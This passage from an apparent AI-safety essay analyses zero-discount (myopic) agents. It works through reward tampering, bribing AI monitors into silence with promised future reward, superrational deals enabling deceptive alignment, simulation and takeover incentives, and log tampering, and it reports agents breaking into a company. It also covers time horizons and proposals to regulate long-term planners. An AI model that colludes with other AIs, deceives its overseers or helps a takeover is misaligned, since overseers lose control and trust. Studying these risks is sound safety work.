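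A discount factor of zero does remove one motive for a larger conflict. A patient agent that has altered the meter gets more reward if the false readings continue, so it has a reason to stop anyone from ever repairing the meter. An agent with a discount factor of zero needs the false reading only until the current step's reward is final. It might still do a lot of damage in that time, for instance by locking operators out of a control room so that they can't correct the reading.

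The threat of later punishment does not deter it either. Suppose cheating earns a reward of 1 today and honest work earns 0.9, but an inspection in seven days will subtract 50 for cheating. An agent with γ = 0.99 values that penalty at about 47 today and works honestly. An agent with γ = 0 ignores the penalty and cheats for the extra 0.1. Its cheating is easier to notice because it has no reason to wait until nobody is looking. Redwood Research likewise expects developers to notice systems that seek reward for the current episode before those systems become dangerous. But under competitive pressure, developers might use such a system anyway, or train it until the signs disappear.

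According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, AI agents that broke into an outside company in July 2026 were apparently trying mainly to learn how a program would score their work. The break-in shows that agents can do serious harm within an episode. These agents may still have given weight to future reward, since an agent that wanted a high score at the end of a long task would have had the same motive.

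Good behaviour is also weak evidence about goals. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) describes a model that could cheat on a programming task but decides not to because graders would probably catch it. The model seeks reward, yet it does what its designers intended. A version that gave future reward no weight would behave well only if it expected the graders to catch it before they set the reward for the current step.

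An agent can also do harm through work that looks good when the overseer judges it but fails later. If an agent designs a building and is rewarded at the handover, it gains nothing from durability that the inspector can't check. In its May essay, Redwood Research says such sloppy work is plausibly the main way fitness-seekers could lead to people losing control. Redwood expects it to hold back safety research more than capabilities research, because researchers can often test by experiment whether a new AI system is more capable, but find it harder to check whether a safety plan will work.

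### Selling the future cheaply

A zero-discount agent may advance a long-term plan because someone more patient pays it to. Suppose a buyer with a daily discount factor of 0.99 values control of a power grid in 30 days' time at 1,000 units, which is worth about 740 units to the buyer today. The factory agent can install the necessary software, which reduces its output today by 0.05 units. It will accept any payment today above 0.05 units, and the buyer would pay up to nearly 15,000 times that amount.

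The myopic agent asks for the same payment even if the plan will destroy its own factory. If the buyer intends to close the factory after 30 days, a patient agent with γ = 0.99 loses later output worth about 74 units today, and will want at least that much in compensation. The myopic agent, with γ = 0, still asks for just over 0.05 units.

The agent could also offer resources instead of money. In the discussion of the shutdown timer, one reader imagined the ten-minute laundry robot building a second AI that would last for years and acquire a lot of resources. The robot would promise those resources to someone who helped it fold laundry right away. A time limit on the robot's own goals does not prevent this, because the helper has a reason to care about what happens later. The timer's designer agreed that it did nothing to counteract such incentives and only avoided creating new ones.

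Another reader suggested that even the patient partner might be unnecessary. In a chain of robots with overlapping deadlines, the first might care about minutes 0 to 10, the second about minutes 5 to 15, the third about minutes 10 to 20, and so on. The second robot can pay the first during minutes 5 to 10 for a machine that will be useful in minutes 10 to 15, and then sell it to the third. Similarly, house buyers pay for a roof that will outlast their own stay because the next buyer will pay for it too. The chain could then invest for the long term even though no single robot in it does.

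This chain does not work for agents with γ = 0. Agents acting in one step care only about that step, so none will pay for something useful only in the next. To work, the chain would need a patient buyer or some way to make deals between steps.

The same lack of loyalty can help developers. They might use one copy of a model to monitor another and reward it for reporting misbehaviour. A monitor that wants only its own reward would report the other copy, since it gains nothing from that copy's success. Redwood Research considers this a crucial advantage over a system whose copies all share a long-term goal. However, the monitored copy might promise to reward the monitor later for staying silent.

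### Incentives from the distant future

A promise of later reward can still matter to a zero-discount agent, because the discount factor applies to the step that a reward belongs to, and training can assign a reward to a step long after it is over. For example, developers might record an agent's work today, inspect it next month and then train the agent on a corrected score, which would still be the reward for today's action.

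If today's action is scored next month, the agent has a reason to work honestly even if the first check is weak. But it also has a reason to care who will control the records by then, because anyone who had seized the developers' computers could give the action a perfect score. MONA forbids approval that depends on later events partly to avoid such incentives.

Mallen's February 2026 post *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?* addresses this problem. According to Redwood Research's later summary, whoever ends up in power will probably spend at least a little on rewarding past AI behaviour that helped them, because rewarding an AI costs so little. They need not have communicated with the AI beforehand. An AI that expects its developers to lose power may therefore work for whoever it expects to replace them. Mallen considers this plausible but quite uncertain.

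A monitor's choice shows what the argument requires. Suppose it receives 0.9 for reporting an attack and 0.6 for missing one, as long as the developers stay in control. If the attacker wins, it gives the monitor a score of 0 for reporting and R for staying silent. Let q be the monitor's estimate of the chance that the attacker wins, and suppose that its own report would not change this chance. Silence is then better if

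0.6(1 − q) + qR > 0.9(1 − q)

If the highest possible score is 1, the monitor stays silent only if q is above 23%, but if the attacker can give it a score of 1,000, a q of 0.03% is enough. A monitor that values higher scores no more than a score of 1 is therefore much harder to bribe.

The monitor must also believe that its reward is the number in the records after any later changes. If it cares only about the score it receives when it reports, the attacker's promise gives it no incentive. If nobody ever changes a score later, training may not determine which of the two scores the monitor cares about, as with the stored rewards of Boxed Myopic AI.

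A myopic AI might help with a takeover if it believes it is living in a simulation run by a future AI that has already taken over, a possibility Joe Carlsmith has discussed. The future AI might create many such simulations and reward the AIs in them for helping. A simulated AI would receive its reward within the present step, so a discount factor of zero would not stop it from responding to the incentive.

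Developers could respond in several ways:

- They could delete the monitor's records, so that nobody can later reward that particular run. If they need to correct a mistake, they can run the monitor again on the same case. Redwood Research suggests this but is unsure how a monitor would weigh other, more expensive ways of rewarding it.
- They could train several copies of an AI in situations that look identical, with reward functions from different people, and deploy only the copy that learned from the developers' own. The AI would then have a reason to ignore everyone else's incentives.
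- They could watch the AI's written reasoning for any interest in outside rewards.
- They could try to convince the AI that they will stay in control. If the belief were false, it would probably make the AI's advice on strategy worse, so Redwood Research would consider this mainly for monitors.

### The button and deals between steps

Even without outside payment or delayed scoring, a zero-discount agent might give up present reward because of how it reasons about its choices. Xu and Hubinger's button gives the agent that presses it +1 and the agent at the next step −10. Any agent with a predecessor therefore gets one of four results:

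| Previous agent | Press now | Refrain now |
|---|---|---|
| Pressed | −9 | −10 |
| Refrained | +1 | 0 |

Pressing is better by 1 in both rows, and the agent can't change what its predecessor did. An agent that considers only what its action causes will press. This way of choosing is called causal decision theory.

But the agents at different steps are nearly identical, so each can expect the others to reason as it does. Each gets −9 if they all press and 0 if they all refrain. In effect, an agent can offer its predecessor a deal in which it refrains if and only if the predecessor did, and Xu and Hubinger calculate that the deal gains it 9 in its own step. They call this reasoning superrationality, and it doesn't require the agent to care about its successor. At this point Xu and Hubinger write that such agents might "press the button", but the argument works only if the agents don't press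 it.

The agents need not be exactly alike. If p is the chance that the predecessor made the same choice, the expected value of pressing is 1 − 10p and the expected value of refraining is −10(1 − p). Refraining is better if p is above 0.55, so an agent that reasons this way would refrain even if its predecessor were only slightly more likely than not to have made the same choice.

Xu and Hubinger use refraining as a stand-in for deceptive alignment, but admit that it is unclear what would correspond to the 10 units. It might be the system's continued existence, since training could change the system a great deal if it failed to deceive. It might also be deployment, which is unlikely for any particular version of the system but could be worth a vast amount to that version.

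A takeover that needed many steps would raise a similar problem of trust. Suppose the agent at each step cares only about the reward for that step, and the agent at the last step gains control of the reward system. It could give all the earlier steps a perfect score for their help, but by then it has nothing to gain by doing so. Philosophers know this problem as Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver will rescue a stranded traveller only if the traveller is sure to pay on reaching town, but once there, the traveller has no selfish reason to pay.

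Redwood Research says that reinforcement learning should in theory favour agents that don't reward earlier actions for their help. When choosing each action, the agent might also leave the risky work to other actions and hope to share the prize. But Redwood doubts that these obstacles are reliable, because once the agent choosing the last action was in control, it could reward the actions that helped while giving up almost nothing. A slight concern for the other actions, or a habit of making deals that benefit everyone and require little sacrifice, might be enough to overcome the obstacles.

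### Uncertainty about the present step

An agent may not know which step it is in. Xu and Hubinger imagine a button that gives +1 to whoever presses it and −10 to every agent in a step after the thousandth. If the agent thinks there is a probability q that it is itself past step 1,000, pressing has an expected value of

1 − 10q

It refrains if q is above 10%. Suppose the agent knows how long the task lasts but not which step it is on, and considers every step equally likely. It will then refrain in any task longer than 1,111 steps. Its reasons are entirely short-sighted, but it behaves as if it cared about agents in the distant future, because it might be one of them.

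In a second example, two myopic agents, Alice and Bob, play a prisoner's dilemma. The game has a 50% chance of swapping their actions and rewarding each agent as if they had made the other's choice. The table gives Alice's expected reward with and without the chance of a swap.

| Alice and Bob choose | No swapping | 50% chance of swapping |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1 | 1 |
| Alice cooperates, Bob defects | −1 | 0.5 |
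| Alice defects, Bob cooperates | 2 | 0.5 |
| Both defect | −1 | −1 |

Alice never does worse by defecting when there is no swapping, but with swapping she does better by cooperating, whatever Bob chooses. Xu and Hubinger compare this to John Rawls's veil of ignorance, the idea that selfish people would choose fair rules if they didn't know what their place in society would be.

An AI that can't tell training from deployment might behave deceptively even after deployment, because as far as it can tell, it could still be in training, and it might gain more from deception than it loses.

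### Counterfactual mugging

The third problem comes from a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. Someone asks you for money and explains that they tossed a coin. If it had landed the other way, they would have given you a much larger sum, but only if they had predicted that you would pay now. Paying can no longer help you, yet people disposed to pay do better on average.

Xu and Hubinger's version has two buttons. STOP gives the present agent +1 and ends the task, so no later agent will exist. DEFERENCE gives the present agent −1 and the previous agent +10. Pressing STOP seems best for an agent that already exists, but the agent may be a simulation that its predecessor is running to decide whether to let the real agent exist. If the simulated agent presses STOP, the predecessor has no reason to continue the task.

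The predecessor gets 1 for stopping. If it defers, it loses 1 but gains 10 if its successor also defers, so deferring is the better choice when it thinks the chance of that is above 20%. If each agent expects the next to defer, the task continues indefinitely, and each agent benefits the one before it by deferring.

Simulating a successor in detail might be hard, but Xu and Hubinger point out that an agent could predict its successor's choice by simpler reasoning. They worry that a deployed system might likewise reason about whether it would exist if it did not serve the goals of its earlier versions. It could then keep acting on those goals, especially if it could do so partially while giving up little.

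### A deliberately limited decision theory

As Xu and Hubinger see it, most of these problems arise because the agent is "too smart". They propose looking for a "dumb decision theory", a way of making choices that ignores such considerations. An agent with this decision theory would:

- defect against copies of itself in a prisoner's dilemma
- cheat on any deal that depends on two parties predicting each other without contact
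- never doubt who or where it is
- refuse to pay in a counterfactual mugging
- never rewrite itself, or build another agent, to reason differently.

Causal decision theory meets the first, second and fourth of these requirements and possibly the third. Xu and Hubinger say it fails the last. Agents that use it do worse on many problems than agents that take account of how others predict them, so they have a reason to change how they reason. A zero-discount agent has this reason only if the change would increase its reward within the present step.

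One commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* felt "a sense of doom" about relying on AI systems that surpass us in many ways but stay dumb in a few. They compared this to wrestling a crocodile by holding its mouth shut, which works because the muscles that open its jaws are much weaker than the ones that close them. Someone replied that the agent would not necessarily be stupid by its own standards, since it might think agents that make such deals were giving up reward for nothing, but conceded that those agents would in fact get more, which was awkward for the proposal.

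The commenter also thought that the third requirement did not address the danger, because an agent can be certain where it is and still believe that it is in a simulation. To be safe, it would have to believe that people created it and that no other intelligence had arranged for those people to exist. The commenter doubted that anyone could shape an AI's beliefs so precisely, and expected building such an agent to be about as hard as aligning an AI directly.

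Xu and Hubinger had suggested that an agent might avoid these doubts if it planned using only its most likely model of the world, as Boxed Myopic AI does. The commenter replied that this would help an agent that thought it might be in a simulation but probably wasn't, while an agent that thought it probably was in one would plan as if it were.

The reader who expected standard reinforcement learning to favour defection in prisoner's dilemmas was more hopeful about some items on the list. This reader thought it would also favour refusing counterfactual muggings, provided the training environments are similar enough to the cases that matter. The reader still worried about simulations, because an agent that responded to them might behave exactly as it is rewarded for behaving, leaving training little opportunity to correct it. The reader also thought it would be hard to guarantee that an agent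 never rewrote itself, because long-term values seemed likely to prevail in an agent that reflected on its goals for long enough.

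## What a short-sighted agent cannot do, and who would accept the cost

An agent that gives future reward no weight passes up a slow takeover because the reward comes later, and it passes up ordinary maintenance for the same reason. Even if developers could train such an agent and trust it, they would use it only if they preferred it to a more patient agent that gets more work done.

### A factory that needs upkeep

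Suppose the factory now needs maintenance. If the agent spends part of each day on upkeep, the factory makes 1 unit a day for good. If it skips the upkeep and runs the machines flat out, it makes 1.25 units today and nothing ever again. Running flat out is worth 1.25 at any discount factor γ, while upkeep is worth 1/(1 − γ), so the agent chooses upkeep only if

γ > 1 − 1/1.25 = 0.2

An agent with γ = 0 compares 1.25 with 1 and ruins the factory on the first day.

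Giving future reward a little weight would prevent this. The table also includes the 100-day takeover that multiplies output by 10³⁰, which becomes attractive at a discount factor of about 0.5.

| Plan | γ = 0 | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.4 | γ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upkeep | 1 | 1.11 | **1.67** | 2.5 |
| Run flat out | **1.25** | **1.25** | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 100-day takeover | 0 | about 0 | about 0 | **160 million** |

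Between 0.2 and about 0.5, the agent maintains the factory and does not attempt the takeover. But the upper end of this range depends on how long the fastest takeover lasts:

| Length of the takeover | Takeover beats upkeep above | Range with upkeep and no takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 365 days | γ = 0.83 | 0.2 to 0.83 |
| 100 days | γ = 0.50 | 0.2 to 0.50 |
| 60 days | γ = 0.32 | 0.2 to 0.32 |
| 30 days | γ = 0.10 | none |
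| 10 days | γ = 0.001 | none |

The range disappears when the takeover lasts about 43 days. If the takeover lasts only 10 days, an agent with a discount factor much above 0.001 starts it and an agent with a discount factor below 0.001 runs the factory at full speed, so no discount factor leads to upkeep.

A discount factor that was safe for one agent can therefore be unsafe for its successor. At γ = 0.4, an agent that needs 100 days to take over the world maintains the factory, but a later version that needs 75 days starts the takeover. The lower end of the range can move too. If running flat out doubled today's output, upkeep would require a γ above 0.5, and the range would contain almost no values even for the agent that needs 100 days.

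An agent within the range would also be of little use for anything slower than maintenance. At γ = 0.4, a renovation that closes the factory for 30 days is worthwhile only if it multiplies output by about 870 billion. Discounting depends only on a reward's size and delay, so it treats a month of renovation the same as a month of plotting. By Thornley's theorem, a more patient agent will also sacrifice more to control its shutdown button.

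An overseer can solve the upkeep problem while leaving γ at zero. A bonus of 0.3 for each day's maintenance makes upkeep worth 1.3 today, so the agent chooses it. As with approval under MONA, this works only for actions whose value the overseer can see.

### The demand for long-term objectives

Factory owners want output for years. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) expects people to want AI systems with long-term objectives for tasks such as running a factory. Carlsmith argues from six premises that AI could permanently disempower humanity, and the second is that people will have strong incentives to build capable systems that plan and understand power.

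Customer demand is only one reason developers might build far-sighted systems. Carlsmith also considers whether the available training techniques will favour systems that plan, and whether planning will emerge as a by-product of other kinds of sophistication. Either could leave developers with far-sighted systems that nobody asked for.

However, Carlsmith notes that short-sighted systems can still do sub-tasks of a longer project. One system could inspect the factory's bearings this morning while another writes tomorrow's delivery schedule, and each would earn its reward when it finished. People would remain in charge of the long-term plan. They would have to divide it into tasks and check each one, and any work they forgot to assign would go undone. In the upkeep example, the machines would break down unless someone had assigned maintenance as its own task.

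An owner who wants long-term results therefore may not need an agent with long-term objectives. Demand for such agents depends on how much better they would do than people who plan for themselves and delegate the steps to short-sighted agents.

### Whether long-range planning gives AI much advantage

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) that the advantage may be small. They call a goal short-term if it ends in a product that people can judge on its own merits, such as a program or a bridge design. A long-term goal, such as maximising a company's value over the next decade, needs a strategy that nobody can assess with confidence before carrying it out.

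Their short-term AI is far less restricted than a zero-discount agent and has more in common with an agent that cares about a whole episode and nothing after it. Winning a game of chess counts as a short-term goal, even though it takes many moves and may require sacrificing a queen.

Barak and Edelman accept that AI with long-term goals may come to exist. But they argue that people would lose control only if it were much more powerful than people who had short-term AI to help them. They imagine two competing firms. One consists entirely of AI, and the other has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers. They doubt that the first would have an overwhelming advantage, for several reasons:

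- The world is hard to predict. A sophisticated weather model beats a simple one by a wide margin over a few days, but the margin shrinks as the forecast gets longer, until neither does better than a rule of thumb. They expect business and political strategy to be similar.
- The people who make long-range decisions don't have the highest cognitive scores. Among Swedish men, chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average on an army test, and doctors about 1.2, though the executives earned three times as much.
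- Long-range behaviour is hard to train. If every step carries a 1% risk of a dead end, 37% of attempts at a 100-step task reach the end, but only about one in 23,000 attempts at a 1,000-step task do.
- Developers may be able to extract useful short-term components from a long-term system, or have it explain its reasoning to a simpler one that can check it.

They also expected that developers would train powerful systems on short-term objectives, and that these systems would stay short-sighted by default. Their example is GPT-3, an early language model that OpenAI trained to predict the next word. A model that optimized for its total score over a long text of its own could write "blah" again and again, which GPT-3 doesn't do. The first few repetitions would score badly, but after about ten, the next "blah" would be easy to predict.

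#### Objections to the essay

The longest critique in the comments agreed that AI would probably have its greatest advantage in short, well-defined work, and that deliberately focusing on it could considerably delay the danger. But the critic thought almost nothing could be concluded from the data on executives, because experience matters a great deal in their jobs, companies don't always choose the most able candidates, and the test measures only some kinds of ability. If anything, high pay suggests that companies think ability matters. The human range may also be too narrow to show what a much more capable planner could do.

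The comparison with weather forecasting is stronger, but it only covers prediction, and a planner can also adjust as events unfold. A company doesn't need to predict next year's prices if it can react to them faster than its rivals.

The critic was also unconvinced that short-term AI would protect people from long-term AI. If AI systems were better than people at most short tasks, people would depend on some systems to guard against others, and the systems they depended on might join the ones they were guarding against. The critic saw no good example of anyone extracting a short-term component from a system with long-term goals.

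The most important objection was that short-term training might not stay short-term. Suppose a company trains an AI to write software. The company can have someone read the code and the AI's explanation, as an overseer would under MONA, or it can run the code and observe the results for the first hour. The second method gives better information, so competition favours it. But it also rewards an AI that hides errors or tampers with the logs for an hour. When the company discovers the tampering weeks later, the obvious remedy is to add those cases to the training data as examples of what not to do.

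The AI might then learn not to tamper, or it might learn to avoid only the tampering that people would later discover. In the second case, it gives weight to what happens weeks ahead, although the company only wanted code. The critic guessed that there was a 40% chance that tampering would become a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the same methods.

One commenter replied that companies would have good reason to prevent this, because a dishonest AI would harm its employer, as a dishonest employee does. Another commenter expected society to bear most of the harm, as with climate change. The critic added that a company can quickly train away any problem common enough to hurt its profits, but such training could teach the AI to look further ahead.

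### How long the tasks are in 2026

AI agents now do work that takes people many hours or days. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long people need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) gave the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, compared with about five for the model before it. The estimate was rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model properly.

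METR updated its measurements in November and added much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

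The trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizon of any one model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under different assumptions. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put a 40-hour horizon anywhere between 17 and 92 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

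The AI laboratories' internal results are mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in September that its agents could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November, OpenAI's figures showed agents completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares the lengths of tasks that models complete 80% of the time. The task lengths derived from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's.

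Agents also do worse when a task calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which METR asked models to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These results fit Barak and Edelman's argument fairly well. A week of programming is short-term in their sense because it ends in a product that others can test, and the models' weakness is choosing what is worth doing. At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue, which is similar to the firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers. But a time horizon measures how much work an agent can complete, and two agents with the same horizon could give very different weight to future reward.

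### Training for results at the end

The training behind these agents is far from γ = 0. Newsroom America, summarising an MIT Technology Review article, says that reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as when a researcher chooses a new direction.

An automatic check usually comes at the end of the work, so training has to pass the reward back to the actions that led to it. Suppose an agent takes one action a minute through a 40-hour task, or 2,400 actions in all. For the first action to get even half the credit for a reward at the end, γ must be at least 0.9997. A developer using γ = 0 would need someone to judge each of the 2,400 actions, or to judge larger steps made up of many actions.

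Developers can currently train on results about as far ahead as they can check them. This favours tasks of hours or days over plans that take years, but the limit is practical, and developers have good commercial reasons to extend it. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of computing spending. Tenfold a year means doubling every 3.6 months, so the November figure shows no slowdown yet.

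### A proposal to ban capable long-term planners

A developer who trains only short-sighted agents bears the whole burden of their limitations but shares the benefit of greater safety with everyone. Michael Cohen, who led the work on Boxed Myopic AI, discussed this problem in September 2024 on the podcast of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. He said that developers could build the boxed agent but that its isolation would be inconvenient for some uses, because it couldn't interact with the economy at high frequency. The interviewer, Jakub Kraus, expected businesses to build AI without such a constraint unless something outside the market intervened.

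A law could make all developers accept the limits of short-sighted agents. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Hadfield and Russell, 2024), published in *Science*, proposes one for "long-term planning agents". It defines these as algorithms designed to produce plans and to prefer whichever plan they expect to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. According to a 2024 summary of the same title by CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Cohen was a fellow, the proposal would forbid developers to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind and would strictly control the resources needed to build them.

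Their main reason is that nobody can test these agents safely. To find out whether an agent would escape human control, developers would have to give it a real opportunity, and it might succeed. They could try to fool it with a simulated opportunity, but an agent that recognised the test would behave well until it was free. In the interview, Cohen warned that years of successful tests on agents that could be fooled would not show how the first agent that saw through the tests would behave.

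Cohen also described what a ban would require:

- Legislators would write the definition into law.
- Experts would list the capabilities that would let an agent escape control, and estimate the computing power and type of training needed to produce them.
- Regulators would use a threshold of computing power as a rough proxy for capability. Cohen was unsure where to put it, and mentioned both "10 to the 20 something" operations and "10 to the 30 something".
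- Systems that purely imitate people would be exempt, because Cohen expects even a very good imitator to act no more capably than the people it imitates.
- Governments would restrict other countries' access to the necessary hardware, or sign treaties with them and verify compliance.

Cohen accepted that such a law would also stop some harmless systems, and wanted governments to relax it as researchers learned to identify which systems were harmless. As smaller first steps, Cohen suggested export controls on hardware and more openness about companies' safety tests.

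An agent that gives future reward no weight would fall outside the definition, because it never prefers a plan for its long-term results. Since the definition concerns what developers design an algorithm to do, regulators could examine the training method without having to determine a model's goals. MONA is harder to classify, because the overseer may approve of a step for its long-term benefits. An agent with a week-long deadline is also hard to classify, because the definition does not specify how long a time horizon must be to count as long.

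The proposal conflicts with the plans of at least one leading laboratory. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. Such a system would presumably have to plan much further ahead than today's agents, though whether it met the definition would depend on how OpenAI trained it.

#### Responses since 2024

The *Science* article has 32 citations in the Scopus database. In the interview, Cohen said that academics were very divided and that many who disagreed didn't identify a fault in the argument. Some called the subject speculative, while others said they were more worried about something else.

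Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, agrees that nobody should develop long-term planning agents but argues that the amount of computation used in training is a poor guide to which agents are dangerous. Much of an agent's ability to reason now comes from computation it does while working, such as searching through many possible plans. Limiting that computation would not work well either, because agents can save results, share them with one another and continue learning.

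Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent may take on its own. Developers can identify and remove single harmful actions, and short sequences are not much riskier, but nobody can be confident that a sequence of thousands or millions of actions optimised by an agent is safe. In the simplest version of the rule, regulators allow sequences of T actions once experience shows that sequences of up to T − 1 have very low risk. The limit could then rise gradually. A 2019 proposal would similarly lengthen an agent's half-life of utility as its developers grew more confident.

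This rule limits what an agent can do without human involvement, whatever its goals are. The rule doesn't depend on training a short-sighted agent, because it would let even an agent that cares about the next century work for T actions. But the simplest version shares a weakness that Osogami identifies in limits on computation. An agent with long-term goals could leave notes or programs for a later run to use, and two permitted sequences would then form one long plan.

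Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, suggest measuring and controlling agency, which they treat as separate from intelligence. Developers could then keep making systems more intelligent while regulators limited their agency. But developers would still have a commercial incentive to build systems with more agency, since customers pay for agents that can finish a long job without help.
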